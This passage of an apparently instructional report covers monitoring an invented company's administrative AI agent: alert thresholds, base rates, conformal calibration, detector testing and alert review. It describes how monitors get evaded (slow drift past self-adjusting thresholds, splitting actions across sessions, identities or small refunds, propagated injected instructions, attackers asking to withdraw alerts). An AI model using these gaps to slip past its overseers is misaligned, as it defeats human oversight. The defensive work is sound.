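Storing the most unusual messages would probably not catch the stolen personnel file, although it is a sensible start. The agent opens and copies files all the time, so Monday's session would not look unusual enough to be stored. The company should therefore also store actions that could matter later, even when they look normal. For each personnel file the agent opens or copies, the monitor could record the file's fingerprint, its location and the session number. Tuesday's attachment would then match Monday's record. The same approach works for changed bank details and newly added recipients, and it takes up very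 little space.

CSTM-Bench can't show how well this would work, because its readers saw only messages to the agent and no tool calls.

The monitor also has to protect its memory from the people it monitors. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker claims in a later message that the earlier sessions were an authorised exercise and asks the reader to withdraw its alert. If the reader complies, the benchmark counts a miss. A company should likewise let only its reviewers clear an entry, and only after they have checked the claim with someone who would know.

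### For how long

A cumulative sum falls back towards zero during normal sessions. If *S* has risen to 5, it falls by about 0.25 per normal session and is near zero after 20 of them. The administrative agent as a whole runs 20 sessions in half an hour, so an attacker who waits until the next day starts again with *S* near zero. The risk scores in Canale's simulation also decay, to a sixteenth of their value after a day.

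Dilution affects the sum too. Suppose an attacker controls one supplier's mailbox and causes two sessions a day that each score 2 standard deviations above normal. Among 1,000 sessions, they raise the daily average by only 0.004, which is smaller than any reasonable *k* and so would not accumulate. But if the company keeps a separate sum for each supplier, the sum for this supplier grows by 1.75 per session and reaches a threshold of 10 at the sixth session, on the third day. If the attacker stops, the sum takes around three weeks to fall back to zero, because only two normal sessions a day bring it down.

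Keeping hundreds of sums, one per supplier, produces the same expected number of false alarms as keeping a single sum over all sessions, because each session updates only one supplier's sum. At this threshold, that is about one false alarm every two days. Each additional way of dividing up the sessions, such as by employee, adds about as many again.

Stored facts need a different rule, because they stay important however many normal sessions follow. A copied personnel file is as sensitive after three months as on the first day, so it makes sense to keep its fingerprint for as long as a copy exists. A new bank account could stay on the list until someone confirms it with the supplier by phone. Keeping old messages is harder to justify, because they contain personal data and most will never match anything.

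### Under which identity

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that remembering past requests helps a monitor only if it can reliably link them to the same actor. The administrative agent's own identifier is too broad for this, because the agent works for the whole company. If the monitor combined everything the agent did in a week, one employee's request to open a file and another's letter to a bank could look like two steps in one theft.

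An identity can also be too narrow. If the company grouped its records by sender, an attacker could send Monday's and Tuesday's messages from two addresses. If it grouped them by agent, a second agent could do Tuesday's part. The file is a better link, because its fingerprint stays the same no matter who asks for it or which agent sends it. This works only while the file's contents stay the same, so the company should also keep records by sender, by the person the agent acts for, and by supplier.

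Dubey's detector, calibrated on one model, wrongly flagged 75% of healthy runs when a different model did the same tasks. When version 3.3 of the agent replaces version 3.2, the company should therefore reset the sums and score the new version against its own baseline. It should keep the list of copied files, because the copies are still in the folder.

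## Setting alert thresholds when real incidents are rare

The best detector that Zavrak tested found 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones, in a benchmark where about six in seven sessions were attacks. Suppose instead that only one in 10,000 of the administrative agent's sessions is bad, or one every ten days at 1,000 sessions a day. At the same rates, the detector would raise about 71 false alarms a day and one true alert about every 11 days. Its precision would be about 0.13% (one true alert in 770).

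### Why false alarms dominate

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *R* and the false positive rate *F*:

precision = *b* × *R* / (*b* × *R* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

The next table keeps Zavrak's recall and false positive rate and changes only the base rate.

| Share of sessions that are bad | True alerts | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 464 a day | 36 | 93% |
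| 1 in 100 | 9 a day | 70 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 a day | 71 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 days | 71 | 0.13% |

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because of this fallacy, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false alarm rate needed for useful precision may be too low to achieve.

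Before an alert, the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate (*R*/*F*), which is about 13 for Zavrak's detector. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only to 14, whereas the false positive rate could in principle fall a thousandfold. For half of all alerts to be true, *R*/*F* has to reach 9,999. With a recall of 0.9, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm every 11 days.

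Adding a second detector helps, but almost all alerts would still be false. The language-model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested flagged 81.5% of unsafe runs and 11.8% of safe ones. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, a flag from it would multiply the odds that a session is bad by about seven, but a session that both detectors flagged would still have only a 0.9% chance of being bad.

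Zavrak's results don't show whether the detector could reach a false positive rate of 0.009% at a higher threshold. The test used a default threshold of 0.5 and had roughly 120 normal sessions, so even one false alarm would give a rate of 0.8%. The false positive rate also had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across repetitions, so the company might get 40 false alarms a day or 100.

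This problem is widespread in research on agent monitors. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. One of the detectors they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12 false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

Precision also depends on how difficult the agent's normal sessions are to classify. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of difficult ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. The monitors in CSTM-Bench similarly had trouble with harmless scenarios that resembled attacks.

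Real security teams face similar odds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

The invented company can only estimate its base rate, and it should count incidents that people report as well as those its monitor finds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

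### From an alert budget to a threshold

A company that doesn't know its base rate can still count its reviewers' hours. The alert budget is the number of alerts they can examine in a given time, and the company can turn it into a threshold in four steps (the figures are invented):

1. Two reviewers have an hour a day each, and an alert takes ten minutes, so they can examine 12 alerts a day.
2. Fixed rules and cumulative sums already produce two alerts a day, which leaves ten for the session detector.
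3. Ten alerts from 1,000 sessions is 1%. Because nearly all alerts are false, the company can use 1% as its target false positive rate.
4. The company scores 2,000 recent sessions that it believes are normal, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at the 20th highest. The detector flags any new session that scores higher.

The detector should not have been trained on the 2,000 sessions. A detector usually fits its training sessions better than new ones, so their scores would be too low, and a threshold based on them would be too low as well.

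Even if nothing changes, the daily count will vary by chance, mostly between 4 and 17. The company could avoid this by reviewing the ten highest-scoring sessions each day, whatever their scores. Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging such rankings using a list as long as the analysts' daily caseload. With a fixed list, however, ten unusual but legitimate payment runs at the end of the month could push a bad session down to eleventh place. A threshold would flag all eleven, so it seems the better choice if reviewers can work longer on busy days.

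A threshold can meet the budget and still produce mostly false alerts. If the detector finds 60% of bad sessions at this threshold, reviewers will see one true alert about every 17 days and 167 false ones in between, which take 28 hours to examine. That time is worthwhile if the true alert stops a large fraud, but not if it finds a misfiled invoice. So although 50% precision is a useful benchmark for the problem's difficulty, a company may sensibly accept much less.

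### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration gives the fourth step a statistical guarantee. It compares a new session's score with the scores of *n* normal sessions, called the calibration set:

*p* = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alert if *p* is no higher than the target false positive rate. If 12 of 2,000 normal sessions score at least as high as a new session, *p* is 13/2,001, or 0.65%, so a detector with a 1% target flags that session.

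The formula works because a new session that is normal and resembles the calibration sessions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it lands among the top *k* is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1). This limit on the false alarm rate holds whatever the shape of the scores' distribution. It holds even for a bad detector, although such a detector would miss most attacks.

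With *n* normal sessions, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). To reach a false positive rate of 0.009%, the company needs over 11,000 normal sessions, or about 11 days of the agent's work. With fewer, the detector could never raise an alert at that target, however strange a session was.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that warns of failing agent runs, using conformal thresholds with a 10% budget. The paper notes that this budget limits false alarms only in expectation. With 2,000 calibration sessions and a target of 1%, the true false-alarm rate could easily be between 0.6% and 1.5%. With a target of 0.009% and the minimum of 11,000 sessions it requires, the true rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the target.

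Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter condition. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than α, a company needs at least

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent normal cases. This is the exact version of the rule of three. It gives 59 cases for a target of 5% and about 33,300 for 0.009%. The table shows what different targets would mean for the invented company, if recall stayed at 0.9.

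| Target false positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Fewest normal sessions | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 a day | 0.9% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 a day | 8% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.009% | 1 in 11 days | 50% | about 11,100 | about 33,300 |

Raising the threshold would lower recall. Gao tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and measured an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold meant for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

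A larger calibration set is also more likely to contain a real incident. If one session in 10,000 is bad, there is a 67% chance that 11,100 unchecked sessions include at least one bad one. At a target false-alarm rate of 0.009%, the highest-scoring session alone sets the threshold. If that session was a theft of a personnel file, the detector will miss every similar theft that scores no higher. Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so reviewers can check the top 20 or so sessions instead of all 11,100.

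### When new sessions differ from the calibration set

The guarantee assumes that future normal sessions are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. A threshold or baseline derived from eleven mid-month days may produce a burst of false alarms at month-end.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) shows how badly setting a threshold can go by testing DonkeyRail, a text-similarity filter that compares an agent's reply with the stored emails the agent used. The filter flags replies that copy too much, because a malicious instruction can spread by making each agent repeat it to the next.

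In the experiment, a planted email told an agent to add seven to a ticket number, print the result, and include the procedure in its reply. Xiao passed that reply to a second agent and the second agent's reply to a third, each with a new ticket number. An attack succeeded if both later agents added seven to their new numbers. With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attacks succeeded, and with GPT-6.1 Sol none did.

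Xiao also collected legitimate replies from each model, half of which quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. For each model, Xiao used 192 of these replies to set a threshold that allowed at most three false alarms, or under 2%. The threshold produced no false alarms on those replies. Xiao then tested it on 192 new replies with different request templates and email formats.

| Threshold | Working attacks caught (Luna) | False alarms (Luna) | False alarms (Sol) |
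|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |
| Set for under 2% false alarms | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 (8%) | 69 of 192 (36%) |

At 1,000 replies a day, a company that expected fewer than 20 false alarms would get about 80 with one model and 360 with the other. In an earlier experiment, the calibration and test replies used the same templates, and the calibrated threshold caused no false alarms on the test replies. This suggests that the changed templates and formats caused the extra false alarms, although Xiao changed both at once and can't separate their effects. The threshold also missed all 13 working attacks in the earlier experiment.

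The lost detections are due more to this filter than to calibration. A legitimate quotation copies more text than a reworded attack, so no similarity threshold can separate the two well. A detector that scores tool calls or data flows might lose far fewer attacks. But any conformal threshold could miss its target as this one did, because all of them rely on the same assumption.

Gao's results support this with a different kind of detector, tested on agents in the AgentDojo benchmark. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculates that if the new tasks had resembled the calibration tasks, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate of at least 18.7%.

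### What a threshold can't settle

Xiao also argues that some errors would remain even with perfect calibration. Suppose Anna Berg, the invented company's head of personnel, asks the agent to send an employee's file to a pension adviser. Sending it is allowed if the company has a contract with the adviser but is a data breach if the contract ended last week, even though the request, file and message are the same in both cases.

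The two cases are like the behavioural twins of Canale and Soulis. A detector that can't distinguish them must give both the same score, so it is wrong about one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, since its expected accuracy on such a pair is 50%. Xiao illustrates this with 64 pairs of transcripts that are identical but have opposite permissions. A fixed verdict was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while a check that also used the permissions was right in all 128.

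Xiao built the pairs to be identical, so they don't show how often such pairs occur in real work. But when harm is rare, even a few matter. If the agent legitimately writes to advisers 50 times for every message it sends to one whose contract has ended, and the transcripts look the same, at most one in 51 alerts about these messages can be true. Raising the threshold would remove the true alert along with the false ones.

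The company could supply the missing fact by keeping a list of approved recipients, with the dates of their contracts, and having the monitor check each outgoing file against it. This check needs no threshold, but it only works if somebody keeps the list up to date.

### Calibrating on whole sessions

The alert budget is set in sessions because reviewers open whole sessions, but many detectors score individual steps. Gao shows that a 5% false positive rate per step becomes 40% per task if a task has ten steps with independent errors. The same arithmetic applies to pooled detectors. A company that sets its threshold for a 1% false positive rate per step would wrongly flag about 5% of five-step sessions, or 49 a day instead of the ten it would get with a 1% rate per session.

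The solution is to calibrate on the highest score from each normal session, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for robots. The rank argument then applies to the session as a whole, even if its steps depend on one another.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) extends the idea to monitors with a memory. It protects language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance. One part of it checks each prediction of a machine's remaining life against earlier predictions that it accepted. The check uses the fact that remaining life never increases, and decreases by at most one cycle per cycle of use.

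With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and a short memory, calibrating on individual stretches of sensor data caused false alarms on 14.0% of normal stretches from simulated engines. Neighbouring stretches overlapped almost completely, and rejected predictions stayed out of the memory, so one false alarm could lead to a series of them. Calibrating on whole engine histories lowered the rate to 3.4%. This method needs at least 1/α − 1 histories, where α is the target rate. That means 19 histories for a 5% target and 99 for 1%. The method limits only the share of false alarms averaged across engines, so a single engine can have many more.

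These figures don't carry over to the administrative agent, because the histories are sensor readings, which are constrained by physical laws in a way that an agent's emails are not. But the method applies to any monitor whose past verdicts affect its later ones. For example, a company might keep a separate risk score for each supplier and leave flagged sessions out of the supplier's history. It should then calibrate on whole supplier histories rather than single sessions. With several hundred suppliers, it could reach a target of 1% if new suppliers behave like the old ones.

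### Separate thresholds by role or severity

A single threshold can produce a much higher false alarm rate on some kinds of work than on others. Suppose the administrative agent handles 900 invoice sessions and 100 staff-records sessions a day. Staff-records work is more varied, so a common threshold might flag 0.5% of invoice sessions and 5.5% of staff-records sessions. That gives ten alerts a day, as planned, but more than half come from a tenth of the sessions. Gao found such a pattern in AgentDojo, where one detector had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in the chat application Slack. The Slack rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 14 cases.

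Separate thresholds for each group solve this, much as ProvAgent's separate tolerances do. If each group has its own calibration set and a target of 1%, the company gets nine false alarms a day from invoices and one from staff records. Arunkumar and colleagues likewise calibrated parts of ConfGuard separately for each set of operating conditions. However, each group then needs enough sessions of its own for calibration. Staff-records sessions arrive at 100 a day, so collecting enough takes one day for a target of 1% but 111 days for a target of 0.009%.

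Equal rates aren't necessarily the best choice, because a leaked personnel file does more harm than a duplicate payment. In principle, a review is worthwhile when

chance that the session is bad × loss prevented > cost of the review

If a review costs €15, a session that could cause a €50,000 loss is worth reviewing when the chance of harm is above 0.03%. For a possible loss of €500, the chance has to be above 3%. The company can't apply this formula exactly, because an anomaly score isn't a probability and there are too few confirmed incidents to convert one into the other. It can still use the formula as a guide and assign, say, six of the ten daily alerts to staff records. That would set the false positive rate at 6% for staff records and about 0.4% for invoices.

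Watching one kind of task more strictly also gives attackers a reason to use another. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts who skim alerts by severity create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. The company should therefore set a higher threshold for low-severity work but keep its alerts on.

For the administrative agent, it makes sense to start with two thresholds, one for each type of task, and divide the alert budget between them by severity. More groups are worth adding only when each has enough normal sessions for its target.

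Allowing more false alarms may add little protection. In ConfGuard's tests, raising the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the cost of false alarms from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision, assuming $45 per alert. A patient attacker could still cause a false maintenance order on 78% of healthy machines' readings, down from 87%.

### Recalibrating after changes

A threshold is out of date once normal scores change, for instance after a new model version, tool or supplier portal. At 1,000 sessions a day, the example company needs less than three hours to collect the 99 sessions required for a 1% target, and about seven hours to collect the 299 required for 95% confidence. It can then tighten the threshold as more sessions arrive and check it again after the next month-end.

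Recalibrating the alert threshold restores the number of alerts but not the detector's ability to find attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on a field of work where all the tools were new, one detector had a false positive rate of 50% to 72%. Resetting its threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions lowered the rate to between 22% and 31%. A neural network recalibrated the same way found only 12% to 27% of attacks, assuming 2% of sessions were attacks. If a detector's scores no longer help distinguish attacks from normal sessions after a change, the company has to retrain it.

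It may seem easier to let the threshold adjust itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule that updates the threshold *q* after every session:

new *q* = *q* + η × (*e* − α)

Here *e* is 1 if the session caused an alarm and 0 if not, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets how fast the threshold moves. Each alarm raises the threshold and each session without one lowers it slightly, so the long-run alarm rate settles at α whatever the agent does, as long as the threshold stays within bounds.

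That is also the rule's weakness. Suppose α is 1%, η is 0.05, and the agent starts to misbehave in every session, which raises all its scores by three standard deviations. According to Atarmla's result, the number of extra alarms is the size of the increase divided by η, or about 60. Most would come on the first day, and then the count would return to ten a day even though the misbehaviour continued.

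Slow change is even harder to notice. If scores rise by 0.0001 standard deviations per session, the alarm rate increases by 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers would see 12 alerts a day instead of 10, even though scores would have risen by three standard deviations after a month. A smaller η produces more extra alarms, but it also makes the threshold slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

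The company should therefore recalibrate only after a recorded and approved change. Before recalibrating, someone should review a sample of the new alerts. If the company does use a self-adjusting threshold, it should plot the threshold's value as well as the number of alerts. In the example of slow change, the alert count barely moves, but the threshold rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every day.

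## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's test score depends heavily on which sessions its developers set aside for the test. Zavrak measured the effect by dividing the same sessions in two ways. One split was random and put sessions from the same task in both the training set and the test set. The other tested the detector only on tasks that were not in the training set.

| What the detector reads | AUROC, shared tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
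|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector did well on tasks that also appeared in its training data, but it wasn't much better than guessing on new tasks. Zavrak attributes this to the detector having memorised the tasks. The benchmark has 80 tasks and about 4,400 sessions, so with a random split, most test sessions have dozens of others from the same task in the training set. Different tasks use different tools, so the tool names and the codes computed from the arguments can identify the task. If most training sessions from a task were attacks, the detector could label a test session from that task an attack without having learned what an attack looks like. The content detector's performance fell less on new tasks, but the share of pairs it ranked wrongly still rose from 0.8% to 10.9%.

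Such leaks from test data into training data are common. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found them in 57% of the papers on language models in security that it reviewed. In its own experiment on finding software vulnerabilities, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. Liu and colleagues held out 10% of the samples from each task to test their TrajAD judge, so its main results also come from tasks it had seen in training.

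The company should test the detector on both familiar and new tasks, and distrust it if it does well only on familiar ones. Testing on familiar tasks is partly realistic because the administrative agent repeats the same tasks every day, but an attacker can pick any task.

### The procedure

The invented company could test a detector in five steps:

1. Train it on sessions from June and July, set the threshold on August, and test on September and October. In further runs, leave one type of task (such as parental leave) or one application (such as team chat) out of the training data and test on it.
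2. Make sure that the test includes difficult normal sessions from month-end, an audit and a migration.
3. Add staged incidents of several types.
4. Run the detector silently on live traffic for at least 31 days.
5. Report the results for each type of incident separately.

Splitting the data by date keeps later events out of the training data. With a random split, a supplier that first appeared in October could be in the training data, so its invoices in the test would not be new to the detector. The company should also fix the threshold before it scores the test months. Canale did this by setting thresholds on three simulated worlds and then scoring seven others.

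Holding out tasks isn't always enough. When Abbasi and colleagues did so, a detector that counted calls to each tool scored 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on familiar ones, because all the tasks in a field of work used the same tools. When they held out a whole field along with its tools, the AUROC of their sequence-reading network fell from at least 0.915 to at most 0.736 in each of the five fields. A good test therefore removes whatever the detector might be recognising instead of the attack. Holding out an application also shows roughly how the detector would perform when the company first added a new one.

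### Difficult normal sessions

Canale's simulation labels harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and responses to technical emergencies, so every false alarm has a known cause. The company can label its own sessions the same way and report the results for each group separately, because an average can hide a week of very poor results.

Suppose there are 1,000 sessions a day, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions and 40% of sessions in which the agent collects documents for auditors. On most days, it raises ten false alarms. During a five-day audit, when 200 of the daily sessions are for the auditors, it raises 88 a day. The average over the year is still only about 11 a day.

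### Staged incidents and synthetic traces

Few companies have enough confirmed incidents to test a detector, and public datasets contain few labelled malicious traces. Del Rosario gave this as the reason for generating synthetic traces. Staged incidents can make up for the shortage, but they tend to resemble incidents the detector's developers had already thought of.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) tests a monitor on written-up incidents from a working agent system. The monitor looks for cases in which the system turns an internal error into fluent but false output; in one case, it turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu derived the monitor's rules from past incidents, so catching all six known cases in the test shows only that the rules work as intended. The monitor caught none of the four new cases, though with so few cases its true recall on new patterns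 could be as high as 53%. Wu also reports that 16 of the system's 24 labelled incidents left nothing for the monitor to read, for instance because a process had died silently. A recall figure that leaves out such incidents is a poor estimate of the share of all failures that a monitor would catch.

Canale found a similar gap. A complete detection system, with a language model reviewing the alerts, caught 57% of attacks in new simulated worlds but 17% of attacks of types not used in tuning. It therefore makes sense for people who didn't build the detector to write some of the staged incidents and keep them from the developers until the test.

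A detector can also score well on synthetic data by learning incidental differences in wording between harmless and attacked traces. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on the words in traces from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999. One word that helped was "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training traces and 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the score, because many other words also differed between the two groups. On AgentDojo, whose traces come from recorded agent runs, the same detector scored 0.520. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

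The company's staged incidents could have the same flaw. If every staged theft sends a file to a newly created test address, an anomaly detector may flag these sessions only because the address is new. To check for this, the company can stage harmless sessions that use the same test accounts. If the detector flags many of those too, its recall on the staged thefts is inflated.

Even a careful simulation overestimates how well a detector will work in practice. Canale's detectors found the activity of hired intruders within the alert budget only once when tested on a real set of login records, which lacked the simulation's other logs and identity tables.

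The next table uses invented counts to show why the company should report each type of incident separately. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for recall based on each count.

| Staged incident | Detected | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel file attached to outside mail | 19 of 20 | 75% to almost 100% |
| Personnel file pasted into outside mail | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| Supplier's bank account changed | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |

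Overall recall is 55%, but that figure depends on how many incidents of each type the company chose to stage. The detector is good at finding attached files and nearly useless against payment fraud.

### A silent run on live traffic

In a silent run, the detector scores real sessions, but its alerts don't reach the usual reviewers or block anything. A small team examines the alerts and records the cause of each false alarm. This is the best way to learn how many alerts the detector will raise, because the company doesn't have to guess what normal work looks like.

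Wu's monitor raised a systematic false alarm on its first day of silent running. After Wu fixed the cause, the monitor ran for 26 days without another. Wu had written down the conditions for switching it on before looking at the data from those days, which is a good safeguard because people who have built a detector usually want to use it. In the 12 days after it was switched on, the monitor raised no alerts, so Wu reported its precision as undefined.

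A lack of alerts can also mean that a monitor is broken. At one point in development, Wu's monitor appeared to be switched on but had no effect. The company can guard against this by regularly running a recorded bad session through the monitor and checking that it raises an alert.

A silent run can't measure recall, and reading a sample of unflagged sessions helps only with common problems. If reviewers read 300 of these sessions and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of all unflagged sessions could still be bad.

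### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The invented company can tolerate a rate of only about 1%, so about 99% of that range corresponds to thresholds it could not use.

Suppose detector A ranks every bad session just below the strangest 2% of normal sessions. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at ten false alarms a day it finds no bad sessions. Detector B ranks 60% of bad sessions above all normal ones and the rest at random. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it finds 60% of bad sessions at the same false-alarm rate, so the company should choose B.

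AUROC also doesn't show whether the developers chose a sensible threshold. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, using AlignmentCheck's standard decision rule, the AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, Llama would raise about 188 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with a precision of 10%, and Claude about 55, with a precision of 32%. On AgentDrift the order reversed, and Claude's precision was only 5%.

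The number of alerts a day and the recall at a fixed limit on alerts are more useful figures. In Canale's simulation, rules that match known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1% of attacks.

Each figure also needs a range. By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms in 300 normal sessions could still have a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean ten false alarms a day at the invented company. The range is wider when sessions are similar to each other, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated their ranges by resampling whole AgentDojo tasks instead of single sessions.

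### Delay to detection

Recall doesn't measure how much damage an attacker does before the first alert. In *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025) measure the time from the start of an attack to the first correct alert. They also measure the share of attacks that trigger at least one correct alert, because one is enough to start a response. For one type of attack, which floods a server with connection requests, a detector flagged only 24% of the malicious data points but caught every attack, after about a second on average.

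One study compared detectors at a false positive rate of 1% per data point. In one test, an attacker scanned a system for open ports, the numbered entry points for network connections. A detector based on decision trees took 10.07 seconds to raise an alert, by which time the attacker had scanned about 300 ports. A neural network that reads data in order took 1.24 seconds, by which time the attacker had scanned 37. But against a flood of packets, the decision trees took 0.09 seconds and the neural network took 9.46. All five detectors tested on this system missed two other types of attack entirely.

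When Puccetti and Ceccarelli allowed more false alarms, the delay before the first alert stayed the same or became shorter. A company therefore has to choose how many false alarms it will accept for a faster response. Puccetti and Ceccarelli recommend measuring the delay and the share of attacks detected at several false positive rates, then choosing the rate that suits the system. Their data come from networks and small devices, but the trade-off should apply to agents too, since lowering the alert threshold cannot delay the first alert.

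An average detection delay can mislead if it leaves out the attacks the detector missed. An isolation forest had the shortest average delay of the five detectors, at 2.2 seconds, but it detected 18% of the attacks. The decision trees averaged 6.8 seconds and detected 50%.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a short delay either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on programs that learn by trial and error. For one type of fault, the detector with the best AUROC (0.697) took an average of 323 steps to raise an alarm, in runs of 334 steps. The fastest detector took 73 steps, but its AUROC of 0.533 was barely better than guessing.

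Published detection delays for agents are rarer and need checking. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that a monitor with adaptive thresholds detected drift from an agent's goal in 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, a gain of 6.7 seconds. The gain for safety violations is 7.5 seconds. But the paper also says that gains across all types of anomaly range from 2.3 to 3.9 seconds, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

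For the administrative agent, counting harmful actions before the first alert is more useful than counting seconds. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent mail out one personnel file a day. At a looser setting, the detector catches 60% of such sessions and raises ten false alarms a day; at a stricter setting, it catches 20% and raises two. If each session has an independent chance of detection, the first alert comes after an average of 1.7 files at the looser setting and five at the stricter one. In practice, the sessions would probably get similar scores, so the stricter setting might never catch the theft.

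### When the attacker adapts

A fixed set of staged incidents can't show how well a detector would work against an attacker who studies it. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations and found that only one included attackers who adapt. They didn't test such attackers themselves.

The company can ask a separate team to read the detector's documentation and try to get staged incidents past the detector in a copy of the four applications. The team should report the detector's recall before and after the team adapts its attacks, how much time it had, and which information it used. An attack that evades the detector should count only if it still misleads the agent and causes the intended harm. If the developers then improve the detector, they need new incidents for the next test. A good result shows only that this team failed in the time it had, so a more patient attacker might succeed.

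### Questions about a vendor's or a paper's claim

- How many alerts a day would the detector raise at our volume, and what share of bad sessions would it catch within our alert budget?
- Did the same tasks or applications appear in both the training and the test data?
- Did the developers fix the threshold before they saw the test results?
- Which difficult normal sessions did the test include, and how many of them did the detector flag?
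- What is the recall for each type of incident, including types that the developers hadn't seen?
- How many sessions and incidents is each figure based on, and what range does that allow?
- How much harm can an agent do before the first alert, and which incidents never cause one?
- Has the detector run on a real company's live traffic, and has anyone who knows how it works tried to evade it?

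## Reviewing alerts and acting on them

Most alerts concern harmless sessions even when the detector has done well in tests, so somebody has to find out what happened in each flagged session and decide whether to stop the agent. To save reviewers' time, Google and OpenAI both start with automatic checks that use little compute, then run more thorough ones on the sessions that remain. People deal with the few cases left.

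### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection service was in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to apply for access. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool for listing stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit policy.

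The first layer scans all traffic with light statistical models. An agent copying a hypothetical catalogue of 5,000 items, 100 items at a time, would make 50 calls in a session that might normally contain three, which should be enough for a flag. In the second layer, a language model reads the flagged session and judges whether the behaviour has a business reason. The third layer inspects individual tool calls. Their starting points (0, 100, 200 and so on) would show that the agent was copying the catalogue and wasn't stuck repeating one request. The customer receives a finding with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions.

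The finding may still be a false alarm, because an agent doing a stocktake would also read a long list page by page. A reviewer has to know who asked for the catalogue and why.

*Google judges an agent's intent at runtime* (2026) describes another Google example, in which a support agent handles a $149 order for a $29 docking station and a $120 software licence. A rule written in English forbids refunds of more than $30 for opened digital goods, so the agent can't refund the licence. An attacker asks for the money in eight refunds of $20. Each refund complies with the rule, but the total is $160, which is more than the order cost, and the anomaly detector flags it. An administrator can respond by adding a rule, which takes effect without changing the agent's code. The new rule should limit the total refunded per order, because an attacker could get around a lower limit per refund by asking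 for smaller amounts.

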